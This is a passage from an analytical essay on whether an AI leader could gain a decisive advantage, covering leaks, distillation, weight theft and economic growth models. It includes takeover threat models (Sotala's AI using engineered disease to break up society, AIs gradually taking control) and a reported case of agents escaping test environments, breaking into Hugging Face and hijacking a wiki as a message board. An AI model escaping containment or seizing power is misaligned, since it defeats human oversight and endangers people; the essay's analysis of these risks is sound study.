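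### How much progress stays inside the leading project

The leader's prospects in this model depend on what share of its new ideas it discovers itself and keeps private. In Kokotajlo's illustration of the wind, that share is 10 percent. In 2021 he still thought a larger share could be decisive, writing that a company that did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

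We can test this estimate with the same numbers. Suppose the whole takeoff contains a century of industrial-era progress, which is 1,000 ideas. A leader that keeps 10 percent of them private gains 100 ideas that the follower lacks, a third of what it needs for dominance. A leader that keeps 30 percent private gains 300, just enough. These totals are the same whether the takeoff lasts ten years or one, so its speed would make no difference if secrets never leaked.

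Now suppose each secret leaks after three years. In a ten-year takeoff, a leader that keeps 30 percent of the new ideas adds 30 secrets a year but never holds more than 90 at once. In a one-year takeoff, it still holds all 300 at the end. Faster progress therefore helps the leader even without a sudden jump, because secrets have less time to leak.

This calculation favours the leader by assuming that the follower makes no private discoveries. But it also omits one of the leader's possible advantages, since a project can use the ideas it hoards to speed up its own research. A company that automates AI research internally could increase its share of progress this way.

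A commenter on Kokotajlo's review made the same point about leaks. Spying and theft depend largely on social processes, so they might not speed up as much as technology does, and a leader could then hoard more ideas than leaders did in earlier periods of rapid progress. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but wasn't sure it would be enough to overcome the automatic shrinkage. He predicted only that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

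He has continued to defend the claim about leaks. In the online discussion of Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he rejected the view that preventing diffusion would take a large, coordinated effort. He argued that if China made progress at 100 times the normal speed, its ideas would still spread to the United States at an ordinary human pace. This argument assumes that followers could not use AI to copy faster, but they might be able to.

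A project that hoards its technology also gives up income. In the discussion of the 2019 essay, Christiano argued that companies let others use their technology because they are paid for it, and they spend the income on developing more. A project that refused to sell would have less to spend on compute than its competitors. Kokotajlo came to see why this would be worse in a booming economy, where investors rich enough to fund a secretive project one year might be poor a few years later compared with those who had invested in companies selling AI. Another commenter suggested that a project could avoid the problem by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies can do this by letting customers use a model over the internet.

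Kokotajlo suggested that a government could tax a fast-growing AI economy and spend the revenue on a secret project, whose budget would then grow with the economy. Christiano's objection is much weaker against such a project. He thought an AI project could have more compute than all its rivals combined only if it already accounted for a large share of world spending, when it would be closer to a coalition of states than to a company. But he agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" in technology and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less and less time if progress accelerated.

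After this concession, which Kokotajlo quotes in his review, the two men disagree mainly about companies. Kokotajlo thought a company might gain control of the US government through lobbying and activism backed by advanced technology, rather than by fighting it. He also thought AIs might already have taken over the company.

They also disagreed about whether a coalition of rivals could stop the leader. Kokotajlo argued that a coalition strong enough to do so would have to keep its research secret from the leader, who could otherwise use the coalition's discoveries as well as its own, and that secrecy becomes harder as the coalition grows. Christiano asked why the leader should be able to spy on everyone else when they could not spy on the leader, and expected an effective coalition to look much like the ordinary world economy. Part of the dispute was about what drives AI research. Kokotajlo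 emphasised a small number of talented people talking face to face, who could keep secrets, whereas Christiano gave more weight to compute, energy and data, which are spread across the economy.

Kokotajlo still believes that a leader could dominate, but he does not advocate racing. According to a summary of a 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He proposes a verified agreement in which the United States and China slow down, make their work radically transparent and spread AI widely. In his model, transparency and diffusion would both reduce the share of progress that any leader could keep to itself.

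### A small edge in one capability

All of these arguments assume that the leader is ahead in most areas at once. Kaj Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), asked instead which abilities an AI would need to defeat humanity, and how good it would have to be at each. If one form of attack is easier than the defence against it, a small edge in that area might be enough. Sotala's example is an AI that is better at biological attack than people are at biological defence, but only moderately good at production and logistics. It could use disease to break up human society, then rebuild with automated factories it had bought legally.

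Sotala says that an attacker taking this route must be able to survive the damage and rebuild, which an AI could not do if it still depended on power stations run by people. The attacker must also be able to aim the attack. Countries generally avoid using engineered pandemics because the disease could spread back to their own populations, but an AI with no biological parts might not have that problem. An AI that valued the lives of existing people would need a less destructive method, and probably more ability. These conditions are harder to meet for a country trying to win a race, because its own people and economy are exposed to the same attack.

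A commenter on Kokotajlo's 2019 essay described a version that would suit a country better, in which a fairly ordinary AI becomes excellent at choosing nuclear targets and planning a nuclear war. Many companies might be able to build it, but only a state with a large arsenal could use it. The first nuclear superpower to have it might gain a temporary decisive advantage without leading in AI generally. The commenter doubted that any country would risk a first strike on that basis.

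*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) also describes a gradual route, in which AIs take over a growing share of the economy, strengthening the incentive to develop more of them and hand them more control. An AI that had gained power slowly could later find a way to become much more capable, so the gradual and sudden routes can combine. The gradual route doesn't require a gap between the leading project and the next one. It could also leave the country that came first without lasting control, because power would have passed to the AIs.

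Outcomes short of complete domination also matter. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from a "major" one, which is enough capability to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A follower's AI could reach that level even if a rival had a better one, because the threshold depends on how much damage the AI can do.

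## How do followers catch up, and would faster progress stop them?

If a leader's secrets take three years to leak, followers learn nothing from them during a one-year takeoff. AI companies have seldom kept an important method to themselves for that long. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model called R1 four months later. Followers can learn from published research and models, the leader's products, new employees and stolen files, or they can make the same discoveries themselves. Automated research would speed up some of these routes and might close others.

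### Published methods and open-weight models

Followers can learn an idea from a research paper, but they still need the means to use it. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Arbel and Tokson recount that OpenAI, then still a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army research scientist writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that rivals once needed years or decades to reproduce a military technology, but can reproduce advances in AI within months or even weeks. The physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for most of a century, yet only nine countries have built a bomb, because enriched uranium is scarce and governments can control it.

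Chips are harder to control than uranium. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but in December 2025 the White House let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. At the time, 18 of the world's 20 largest AI chip clusters mainly used chips of the H200's generation. Leaders have more control over what they publish. OpenAI, for example, revealed little about how o1 worked.

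The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify the model, so followers gain its abilities as fast as they can download it. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, outside developers produced improved versions within weeks. The original developer can also learn from followers. DeepSeek built small versions of R1 on Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques.

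A model's weights do not show how to train a better successor. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one popular ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot promised to release the weights but did not disclose its training data or methods. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. At one byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of about twenty H200 chips, and serving millions of users would take far more chips. The leading American companies keep their best weights private, so most of the models that spread through released weights now come from China.

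### How DeepSeek caught up with o1

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, and tends to do better with more computing time. Researchers had long speculated that this would unlock new abilities. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 confirmed it, so competitors could redirect their work towards a goal they knew was achievable. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the estimates of *r*, thinks that even a graph in OpenAI's announcement helped imitators, because it showed how performance rose with computing time.

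A follower can benefit from a leader's discovery without learning the method. It still has to do the research, but it knows the research can succeed. Academics took several years to rediscover the ideas behind public-key cryptography without knowing that anyone had already found them. A leader can withhold this knowledge only by keeping the result secret, and even then a follower may reach the same result independently.

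The four months between o1 and R1 understate OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI had the method working before it released o1. DeepSeek also had a strong model of its own, V3, to apply the method to. A company without a good base model, or the compute to train one, would have taken longer.

Hiring probably explains little of DeepSeek's success. An analysis cited in the Modern War Institute article found that nearly all of R1's roughly 200 authors had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China. Researchers were also moving between countries less than before. Engineers who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. But recruiting someone takes months, and a leader can limit what any one employee knows, though this somewhat hinders its own research.

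DeepSeek may have had more direct help from American models, by training on their answers.

### The disputes over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large model to a smaller one. Companies routinely distill their own models. The disputes are about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

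The follower can choose which skills to copy and doesn't need the leader's weights. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) adds that a stronger model can clean the follower's training data and grade its model's work. Because this runs on the leader's computers, the follower can use its own compute for other things. But the follower still needs a base model and enough chips to train it.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its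 models' outputs.

In April, a White House memorandum described "industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation by foreign entities based mainly in China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips. Hours later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. By 30 September, OpenAI had decided that Moonshot had done so, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

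The alleged number of exchanges had also grown. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. It attributed another 23 million in those months to Moonshot, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

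Chinese commentators see the accusations as an attempt to hold China back. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called them a "kick away the ladder" tactic and said the whole industry uses distillation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, in the state-owned *Global Times*). In September China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

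How much distillation helped is much less clear. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. They list a dozen models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But several of these, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they could have contributed to later versions but not to the original R1, which caught up with o1.

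CNAS compares the amount of text in the 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's February statement with R1's training data. By one estimate, the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (small pieces of text). The examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 contained about 6.4 billion. CNAS concludes that even a third of the alleged total would be larger by orders of magnitude. However, DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges, or about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens if they were of average length. That is less than R1's own dataset, though DeepSeek may have collected more undetected.

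Measuring distillation's effect properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that nobody outside the Chinese companies has what this requires. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a Washington think tank, cautions that test scores cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of China's own engineering. On the index it uses, the American lead shrank until R1 appeared, then grew again during 2025 while the alleged campaigns continued, so distillation did not close the lead, though it may have kept it from growing more.

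The companies also have commercial reasons to emphasise distillation. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports, and argues that Chinese progress doesn't show the limits have failed, because much of that progress came from American models.

Distillation can begin almost as soon as a model is available. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Companies can respond by checking customers' identities and sharing information about suspicious accounts. They can also subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, as the agencies recommend. Martindale notes that followers can also buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop.

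A leader can protect an ability more reliably by not offering it to the public. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 against American models with some of the American models' safeguards switched off, and K3 was much weaker at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests one reason is that Anthropic blocks advanced requests for such exploits, so Claude's public answers would contain few examples to copy. Moonshot may also have put less effort into these skills.

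### Theft of weights and methods

Unlike distillation, theft can give a follower a model that the leader has never released. The follower can use stolen weights as soon as it has the hardware and skill to run them, and stolen methods help it build the next model.

In 2024 the research organisation RAND defined five levels of security for model weights:

| Level | Attackers the laboratory could probably stop |
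|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to be at security level 2 or 3, and were very unlikely to reach level 4 or 5 through quick fixes over a few months. In October 2026, Parrack wrote in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that laboratories were still not on track to withstand attacks by a state, though this judgement is based on RAND's 2024 report, not a new measurement. Parrack concludes that the American lead in research is "functionally illusory" if China can copy much of it overnight, and that a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security.

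Compute is different because a follower can't copy it. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. With equally capable AI, the American laboratory might do research 1.9 times as fast. Suppose a Chinese laboratory steals the leader's best model when the leader's capability is doubling every month. The two laboratories start with equal capability, but the follower's doubles only every 1.9 months. After six months the leader is about seven times as capable, and the follower has to steal a newer model to catch up again.

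### Would automated research make secrets easier to keep?

Automated research could speed up catching up as well as invention, but some steps would still depend on people, chips or the leader's decisions.

| Channel | What AI could speed up | What could still hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Understanding and testing ideas | The leader's decision to publish |
| Open-weight models | Adapting the model | Getting enough chips to run it |
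| Distillation | Preparing questions and using the answers | Waiting for access to the leader's model |
| Hiring | Very little | Recruiting people and settling them in |
| Theft | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Recruiting spies, and the leader's defences |
| Independent discovery | Most of the research | Experiments that need scarce chips |

Kokotajlo had argued that leaks would continue at an ordinary human pace. In a 2025 debate with Davidson, he went further, saying he expects leaks to become rarer once AI does the research, because fewer people, perhaps none, would know the important secrets and a human spy could not take a job in a workforce made up of AIs. He also thinks that it would be easy to stop AIs from leaking, and that a leader well into an intelligence explosion would be much harder to hack.

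Recent events cast doubt on how easily companies can contain their AIs. Parrack recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and took over a German software wiki to use as a message board. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Parrack does not report that any agent passed secrets to a rival, but a company that can't confine its agents to a test environment can't be sure they won't leak its secrets.

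Automation also increases what a follower gains by stealing a model, because once AI does most of the research, the stolen weights provide much of the leader's research workforce. AI has made hacking faster too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used AI to go from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A leader's own AI could strengthen its defences, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

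Davidson agrees that automation would reduce human spying, and he expects hacking to become less of a problem too. But he thinks spying and hacking account for only a small share of diffusion, and that OpenAI revealed more by selling and publicising o1. AI is also worth more to companies that combine it with factories, materials and workers, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson therefore expects American companies to compete to sell AI abroad, where customers could use it to design and build new products that other companies could study.

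Kokotajlo agrees that the leader would sell, but expects it to keep its best AI and sell the second-best. Davidson thinks much depends on how many companies share the lead. If several American companies do, competition could push them to sell their most capable models, even to customers who would use them to copy other American technology. If a single company led and had also developed that technology, it would have good reason to refuse to sell to those customers.

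They also disagreed about how quickly followers could copy. Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention more than imitation, since an imitator starts with clues such as a product it can take apart. Kokotajlo replied that AI would speed up both equally only if both sides had similarly good AI. In *AI 2027*, the scenario he co-wrote, the leader's algorithms eventually improve a hundred times faster than they would without AI. At that point, AI at a project six months behind still can't match the best human researchers. Even a project three months behind might need a month or two to copy a product, which could be obsolete by then.

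Davidson conceded much of this. He estimated that a six-month lead in such an explosion might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. But he expects the explosion to eventually fizzle out, after which followers would obtain equally good AI. They could then catch up if the leader still needed years to build the robots and factories that would make its lead permanent. Kokotajlo thinks factories would expand too quickly for that, or that the leader would find a way to slow its rivals first.

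### When copying could keep pace

The effect of faster progress depends on how much of the copying time it shortens. Suppose a follower takes four months to copy an advance, as DeepSeek did with o1. Suppose also that AI cannot shorten one of those months, perhaps because the follower has to wait for chips or a training run. If capability doubles every six months, the four-month delay leaves the leader 1.6 times as capable as the follower. Now suppose automated research makes the leader's capability double every month.

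| Speed of the follower's research | Time to copy | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 16 times |
| Twice as fast | 2.5 months | About 6 times |
| Six times as fast, like the leader's | 1.5 months | About 3 times |

A follower whose research has sped up as much as the leader's stays fairly close. A follower that still relies on human researchers falls far behind, even though it copies as quickly as DeepSeek did. A follower could therefore keep pace by copying if it automates its own research at nearly the same time as the leader, or if it can buy the leader's best AI to do the copying.

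The month that AI cannot shorten matters more as progress speeds up. If capability doubled every week, the leader would become about 20 times as capable during that month. At that speed, a follower could keep up by copying only if it already had the chips it needed and could train new models very quickly.

These figures also assume that the leader releases each advance immediately. If it kept each one private for three months, and the follower learned nothing in the meantime, every advantage in the table would be eight times as large. The follower whose research was as fast as the leader's would then be about 23 times less capable. Such secrecy could change Arbel and Tokson's conclusion that racing ahead often helps competitors catch up. Their main example, o1, was a public product, but a leader in a fast takeoff might prefer to use its best AI for its own research.

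Withholding a model prevents distillation but not theft. If a rival can repeatedly steal the weights, it can copy advances that the leader hasn't announced. A leader that begins a fast takeoff at security level 2 or 3 might have only a few months to reach level 5, unless its new AI can do the work much faster than people could.

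## Can a lead compound through the economy without an intelligence explosion?

A country with better AI could use it in more factories and offices, earn more, and spend the income on chips to run more AI. Its lead might then grow every year, even if rivals copied its methods and AI never sped up its own development. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, presents a mathematical model of when this would happen.

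Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state in which economic feedback widens a lead until no policy available to the follower could restore the balance in time to matter. The advantage is in resources, and Sytsma doesn't claim that the leader would want to dominate anyone or could turn its wealth into political or military control.

### Three gaps that feed one another

The model contains two blocs, a leader and a follower. Each makes a single product from physical capital and labour, and AI can do any work that a person can. Sytsma tracks three gaps between the blocs:

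- Technology (*x*): how much more a unit of labour produces in the leader's economy because its AI and methods are better.
- Deployment (*z*): how much more AI labour the leader puts to work.
- Hardware (*h*): how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and electricity.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

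A country can have excellent AI but make little use of it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) similarly argues that a state with AGI would still need to apply it to valuable tasks at a competitive cost, which could sometimes be unworkable.

The leader starts with a temporary advantage in all three areas, lasting between 3 and 24 months. Once that has faded, the gaps change according to three equations:

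- d*x*/d*t* = *λx* · *x* + *β* · min(*z*, *h*)
- d*z*/d*t* = *ρ* · *x* + *λz* · *z* − *τ* · max(*z* − *h*, 0)
- d*h*/d*t* = *μ* · *y* + *λh* · *h*

The three *λ* terms are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink by itself. A negative value means the gap shrinks, because followers copy technology, adopt AI and build their own data centres. At −0.14, a gap halves in about five years.

The other terms connect the gaps. Using AI at scale produces data and experience that improve the technology, and *β* measures the strength of this effect. Better technology encourages wider use (*ρ*), and extra income pays for more hardware (*μ*). The income gap, *y*, is the leader's lead in output per person, which rises with its technology, deployment and capital stock.

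In this model, the leader runs short of hardware when its lead in deployment exceeds its lead in hardware. The term with *τ* then pulls deployment back towards what the hardware allows. The leader also learns only from the AI it can run, so the technology equation uses the smaller of *z* and *h*.

### When the gaps widen by themselves

In this model, a positive *λx* represents an intelligence explosion. The technology gap is then self-reinforcing, and the blocs always diverge. But Sytsma finds that they can also diverge when *λx* is negative, meaning the follower is steadily catching up on technology.

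If hardware is plentiful, the gaps widen when

*βρ* > *λx* × *λz*

The left side is the strength of what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, a loop in which deployment improves technology and better technology extends deployment. The right side reflects how quickly the two gaps fade.

If hardware is scarce, the gaps widen when

*βμ* > *λx* × (*λh* + *μ*)

In this loop, the leader spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from it, improves its technology and earns more again. The shortage of hardware slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead, because a poorer follower can't afford to build as much. If investment responds slowly to new opportunities, the income gap takes longer to open, but a leader that meets this condition still pulls away.

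Sytsma illustrates the difference with a case he calls the "stable gap".

| Value | Effect on the leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| *λx* = *λz* = *λh* = −0.15 | Each gap, left alone, halves in about 4.6 years |
| *β* = 0.2 | Running twice as much AI adds about 15 percent a year to the leader's relative technology |
| *ρ* = 0.4 | Having technology twice as good adds about 32 percent a year to its relative deployment |
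| *μ* = 0.05 | Having twice the income adds about 3.5 percent a year to its relative hardware |

With plentiful hardware, the gaps widen because *βρ* (0.08) is greater than *λx* × *λz* (0.0225). With scarce hardware, the gaps close because *βμ* (0.01) is less than −0.15 × (−0.15 + 0.05), which is 0.015.

However, the gaps close very slowly. We calculate that these values give them a half-life of about 32 years once hardware is scarce, though each would halve in less than five years without the feedback. The lead is temporary in the model, but a government might reasonably consider it worth racing for.

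The result is also sensitive to investment. Sytsma treats *μ* as roughly the share of national output that goes into AI infrastructure, so 0.05 means 5 percent. With the other values unchanged, the gaps would start to widen at about 6.4 percent. Sytsma puts global spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025 at about $410 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of world output. Even if *β* were 1, the highest value Sytsma considers, investment would have to reach about 2 percent of output for the income loop to overcome fading this fast.

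### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. He counted a hundredfold income gap as an extreme advantage. A leader starting from parity must grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year for 20 years to open a gap that large.

The blocs converged in 844 runs, or 21 percent. The gap between them reached a hundredfold in 2,024 runs, or 51 percent. In the other 1,132 runs the blocs diverged more slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. So although the blocs diverged in four-fifths of the runs, it would be misleading to say that the leader achieved dominance in all of those.

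In this model, a longer head start widened the gap by giving the leader more to compound, but it hardly affected whether the blocs diverged. That depended on the feedback, and 20 to 24 percent of runs converged at every length of head start. When capital adjusted quickly, lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent. When capital adjusted slowly, the share rose from 39 to 58 percent.

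Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it through the income and hardware loop, and only two through the development flywheel. The flywheel rarely keeps going on its own because growing deployment soon runs short of hardware. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one, and the fastest runs with an explosion took about three years.

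In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma concludes that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions", because 40 to 60 percent of simulations reached the hundredfold gap. That conclusion depends heavily on the ranges he chose.

### How much the ranges decide

Sytsma drew *λx* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs contain an intelligence explosion by assumption. The results look very different when runs with an explosion are separated from those without one.

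| Outcome after 20 years | Explosive runs (about 2,500) | Other runs (about 1,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocs converge | None | 56 percent |
| Blocs diverge, but by less than a hundredfold | 22 percent | 38 percent |
| Gap reaches a hundredfold | 78 percent | 5 percent |

We calculated these percentages from Sytsma's counts, and he does not report them. They suggest that an economic lead can become overwhelming without an intelligence explosion, but this is uncommon even when the other feedbacks vary widely.

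If the probability of an intelligence explosion is 10 percent rather than five-eighths, the same rates imply about a 13 percent chance of a hundredfold gap. If it is 50 percent, they imply about a 42 percent chance. Neither figure is a forecast, because the other ranges are also guesses. Sytsma says that *β* and *ρ* have no empirical precedent, and lets both vary from zero to one.

Scarce hardware accounts for most of the convergence. Using the same ranges, we calculate that only about 14 percent of the non-explosive runs would converge if hardware were plentiful in every run, compared with the 56 percent that did. A leader with enough chips is therefore much more likely to pull away, even if its technology leaks at the same rate.

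The top of the range for *λx* comes from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress. Sytsma assumes that automation makes the leader's software improve four times as fast, that half of this improvement matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after copying. The result is about 0.53 a year, which he rounds down to 0.50.

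The problem with this step is that 0.53 is the leader's extra speed of improvement, whereas *λx* grows in proportion to the size of the gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the leader pulls away faster in the model than the estimate implies, by a growing margin. Sytsma acknowledges a related limit on the model, since the gap would settle at a very large but finite size if followers catch up faster the further they fall behind.

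Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer some evidence on whether *λx* is positive now. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their calibration, this would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9 percent more productive since coding agents launched, though they think the figure has been rising.

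Leaving copying aside, a positive *λx* roughly means that progress accelerates in this way, since the better AI also improves faster. With copying, the feedback must be even stronger for the gap to widen. The estimate of 9 percent therefore suggests that *λx* was still negative in September 2026. But Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out crossing the threshold soon, and they describe how higher output could pay for more compute and data. The economic loops could therefore help start an explosion as well as substitute for one.

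### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested two policies a follower could adopt after the leader had become five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which slows its research and expansion. "Ecosystem containment" limits the leader's sales in other countries through standards, purchasing rules and similar barriers. Sytsma restarted the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap from the point where the gap was fivefold, this time with a policy in place.

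| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, with an explosion | Hundredfold gap avoided, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3 percent | 30 percent |
| Denial | Medium | 6 percent | 68 percent |
| Denial | Strong | 12 percent | 93 percent |
| Containment | Weak | Under 1 percent | 10 percent |
| Containment | Medium | Under 1 percent | 15 percent |
| Containment | Strong | Under 1 percent | 19 percent |

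Late intervention therefore works much better against a lead that grows through investment than against an intelligence explosion. This is partly because even strong denial lowers *λx* by only 0.06, while the explosive runs have values of up to 0.50. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would do better, if such a policy existed. The results without an explosion come from only about 80 runs.

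Sytsma's main advice is that the timing of denial matters more than its strength. This is clearest in explosive runs, where strong denial prevents a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time if the follower acts early. Without an explosion, the effect of strong denial varies little among the earlier starting points, and strength matters a great deal. At a fivefold gap, strong denial succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

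The follower must also be able to carry out the policy. If the United States leads, the follower is China, which has some leverage through its rare earth exports. But the United States and its allies control much of the supply chain for advanced chips, so China can't impose the kind of chip controls that the United States has imposed on it.

A fivefold gap in income per person might not look like an emergency either. American output per person is already about six times China's at market exchange rates, yet China can still build leading AI models because its much larger population gives it a large total economy. Sytsma starts both blocs at parity and measures income per person, so his thresholds don't apply directly to the balance between the United States and China.

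### If people remain necessary

Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and adds the two together, counting each unit of AI labour as between 1 and 16 human units. The upper figure assumes that AI works about four times as many hours as a human and is up to four times as efficient.

If people remain necessary for some work, adding more AI brings diminishing returns. Sytsma shows that this multiplies the strength of the loops through deployment by a factor between zero and one. The factor is close to zero while AI does little compared with people, and close to one when AI dominates. In the "stable gap" case with plentiful hardware, a factor of one-quarter would reduce *βρ* from 0.08 to 0.02, just below the 0.0225 needed for divergence, so the gap would close instead of widening.

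Sytsma concludes that imperfect replacement may not prevent a decisive economic advantage, but would probably change when and how one develops. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which human thinking limits what AI can add to output as long as it remains essential. Once it is no longer essential, growth probably accelerates until physical capital, such as compute and robots, becomes the limit.

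A shortage of physical capital would favour whichever country could build fastest, which might not be the one with the best AI. Sytsma notes that China, with its record in large-scale deployment and construction, has ways to gain an economic advantage without having the best models. Export controls that keep China behind in AI might then fail to keep it behind economically.

### Davidson's case for outgrowing the world

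Davidson reaches a stronger conclusion from a simpler growth model in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. Today, a country that becomes richer can buy more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. Once AI and robots can do all the work, the country could turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Davidson expects this loop to make the growth rate rise over time, which is called superexponential growth. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

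His illustration uses a hyperbolic equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* *Y*₀ *t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is proportional to output, so when a country's output doubles, its growth rate doubles too. The larger of two countries therefore increases its relative lead, whereas under ordinary exponential growth two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size.

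Suppose that the leader's economy is 50 percent larger than the follower's, and that it starts by growing at 3 percent a year.

| Year | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate | Leader's output compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 percent | 2 percent | 1.5 times |
| 20 | 7.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.25 times |
| 30 | 30 percent | 5 percent | 6 times |
| 33 | 300 percent | 5.9 percent | 51 times |

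Neither economy makes a sudden jump, and the follower always reaches each level of output about 17 years after the leader. But as growth accelerates, the leader's economy grows far more in those 17 years. A few months after year 33 the equation gives infinite output, so it can describe only the period before physical limits take over.

Davidson's argument applies even if growth stays finite. He estimates that a country 50 percent larger than another is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate. If output eventually doubled every two years, those 14 years would amount to seven doublings, and the leader would be 128 times as large as the other country. He thinks output might double in weeks at the limits of technology.

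Davidson's argument therefore doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but it does require growth to be extremely fast by historical standards. The initial difference in size accounts for most of the leader's advantage. A country whose only advantage was a six-month lead would be just 19 percent larger than its rival if output doubled every two years. To be 64 times as large, it would need output to double every month. A country with a lead of many years can entrench it under much slower growth than a country with a lead of months.

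### Trade and self-sufficiency

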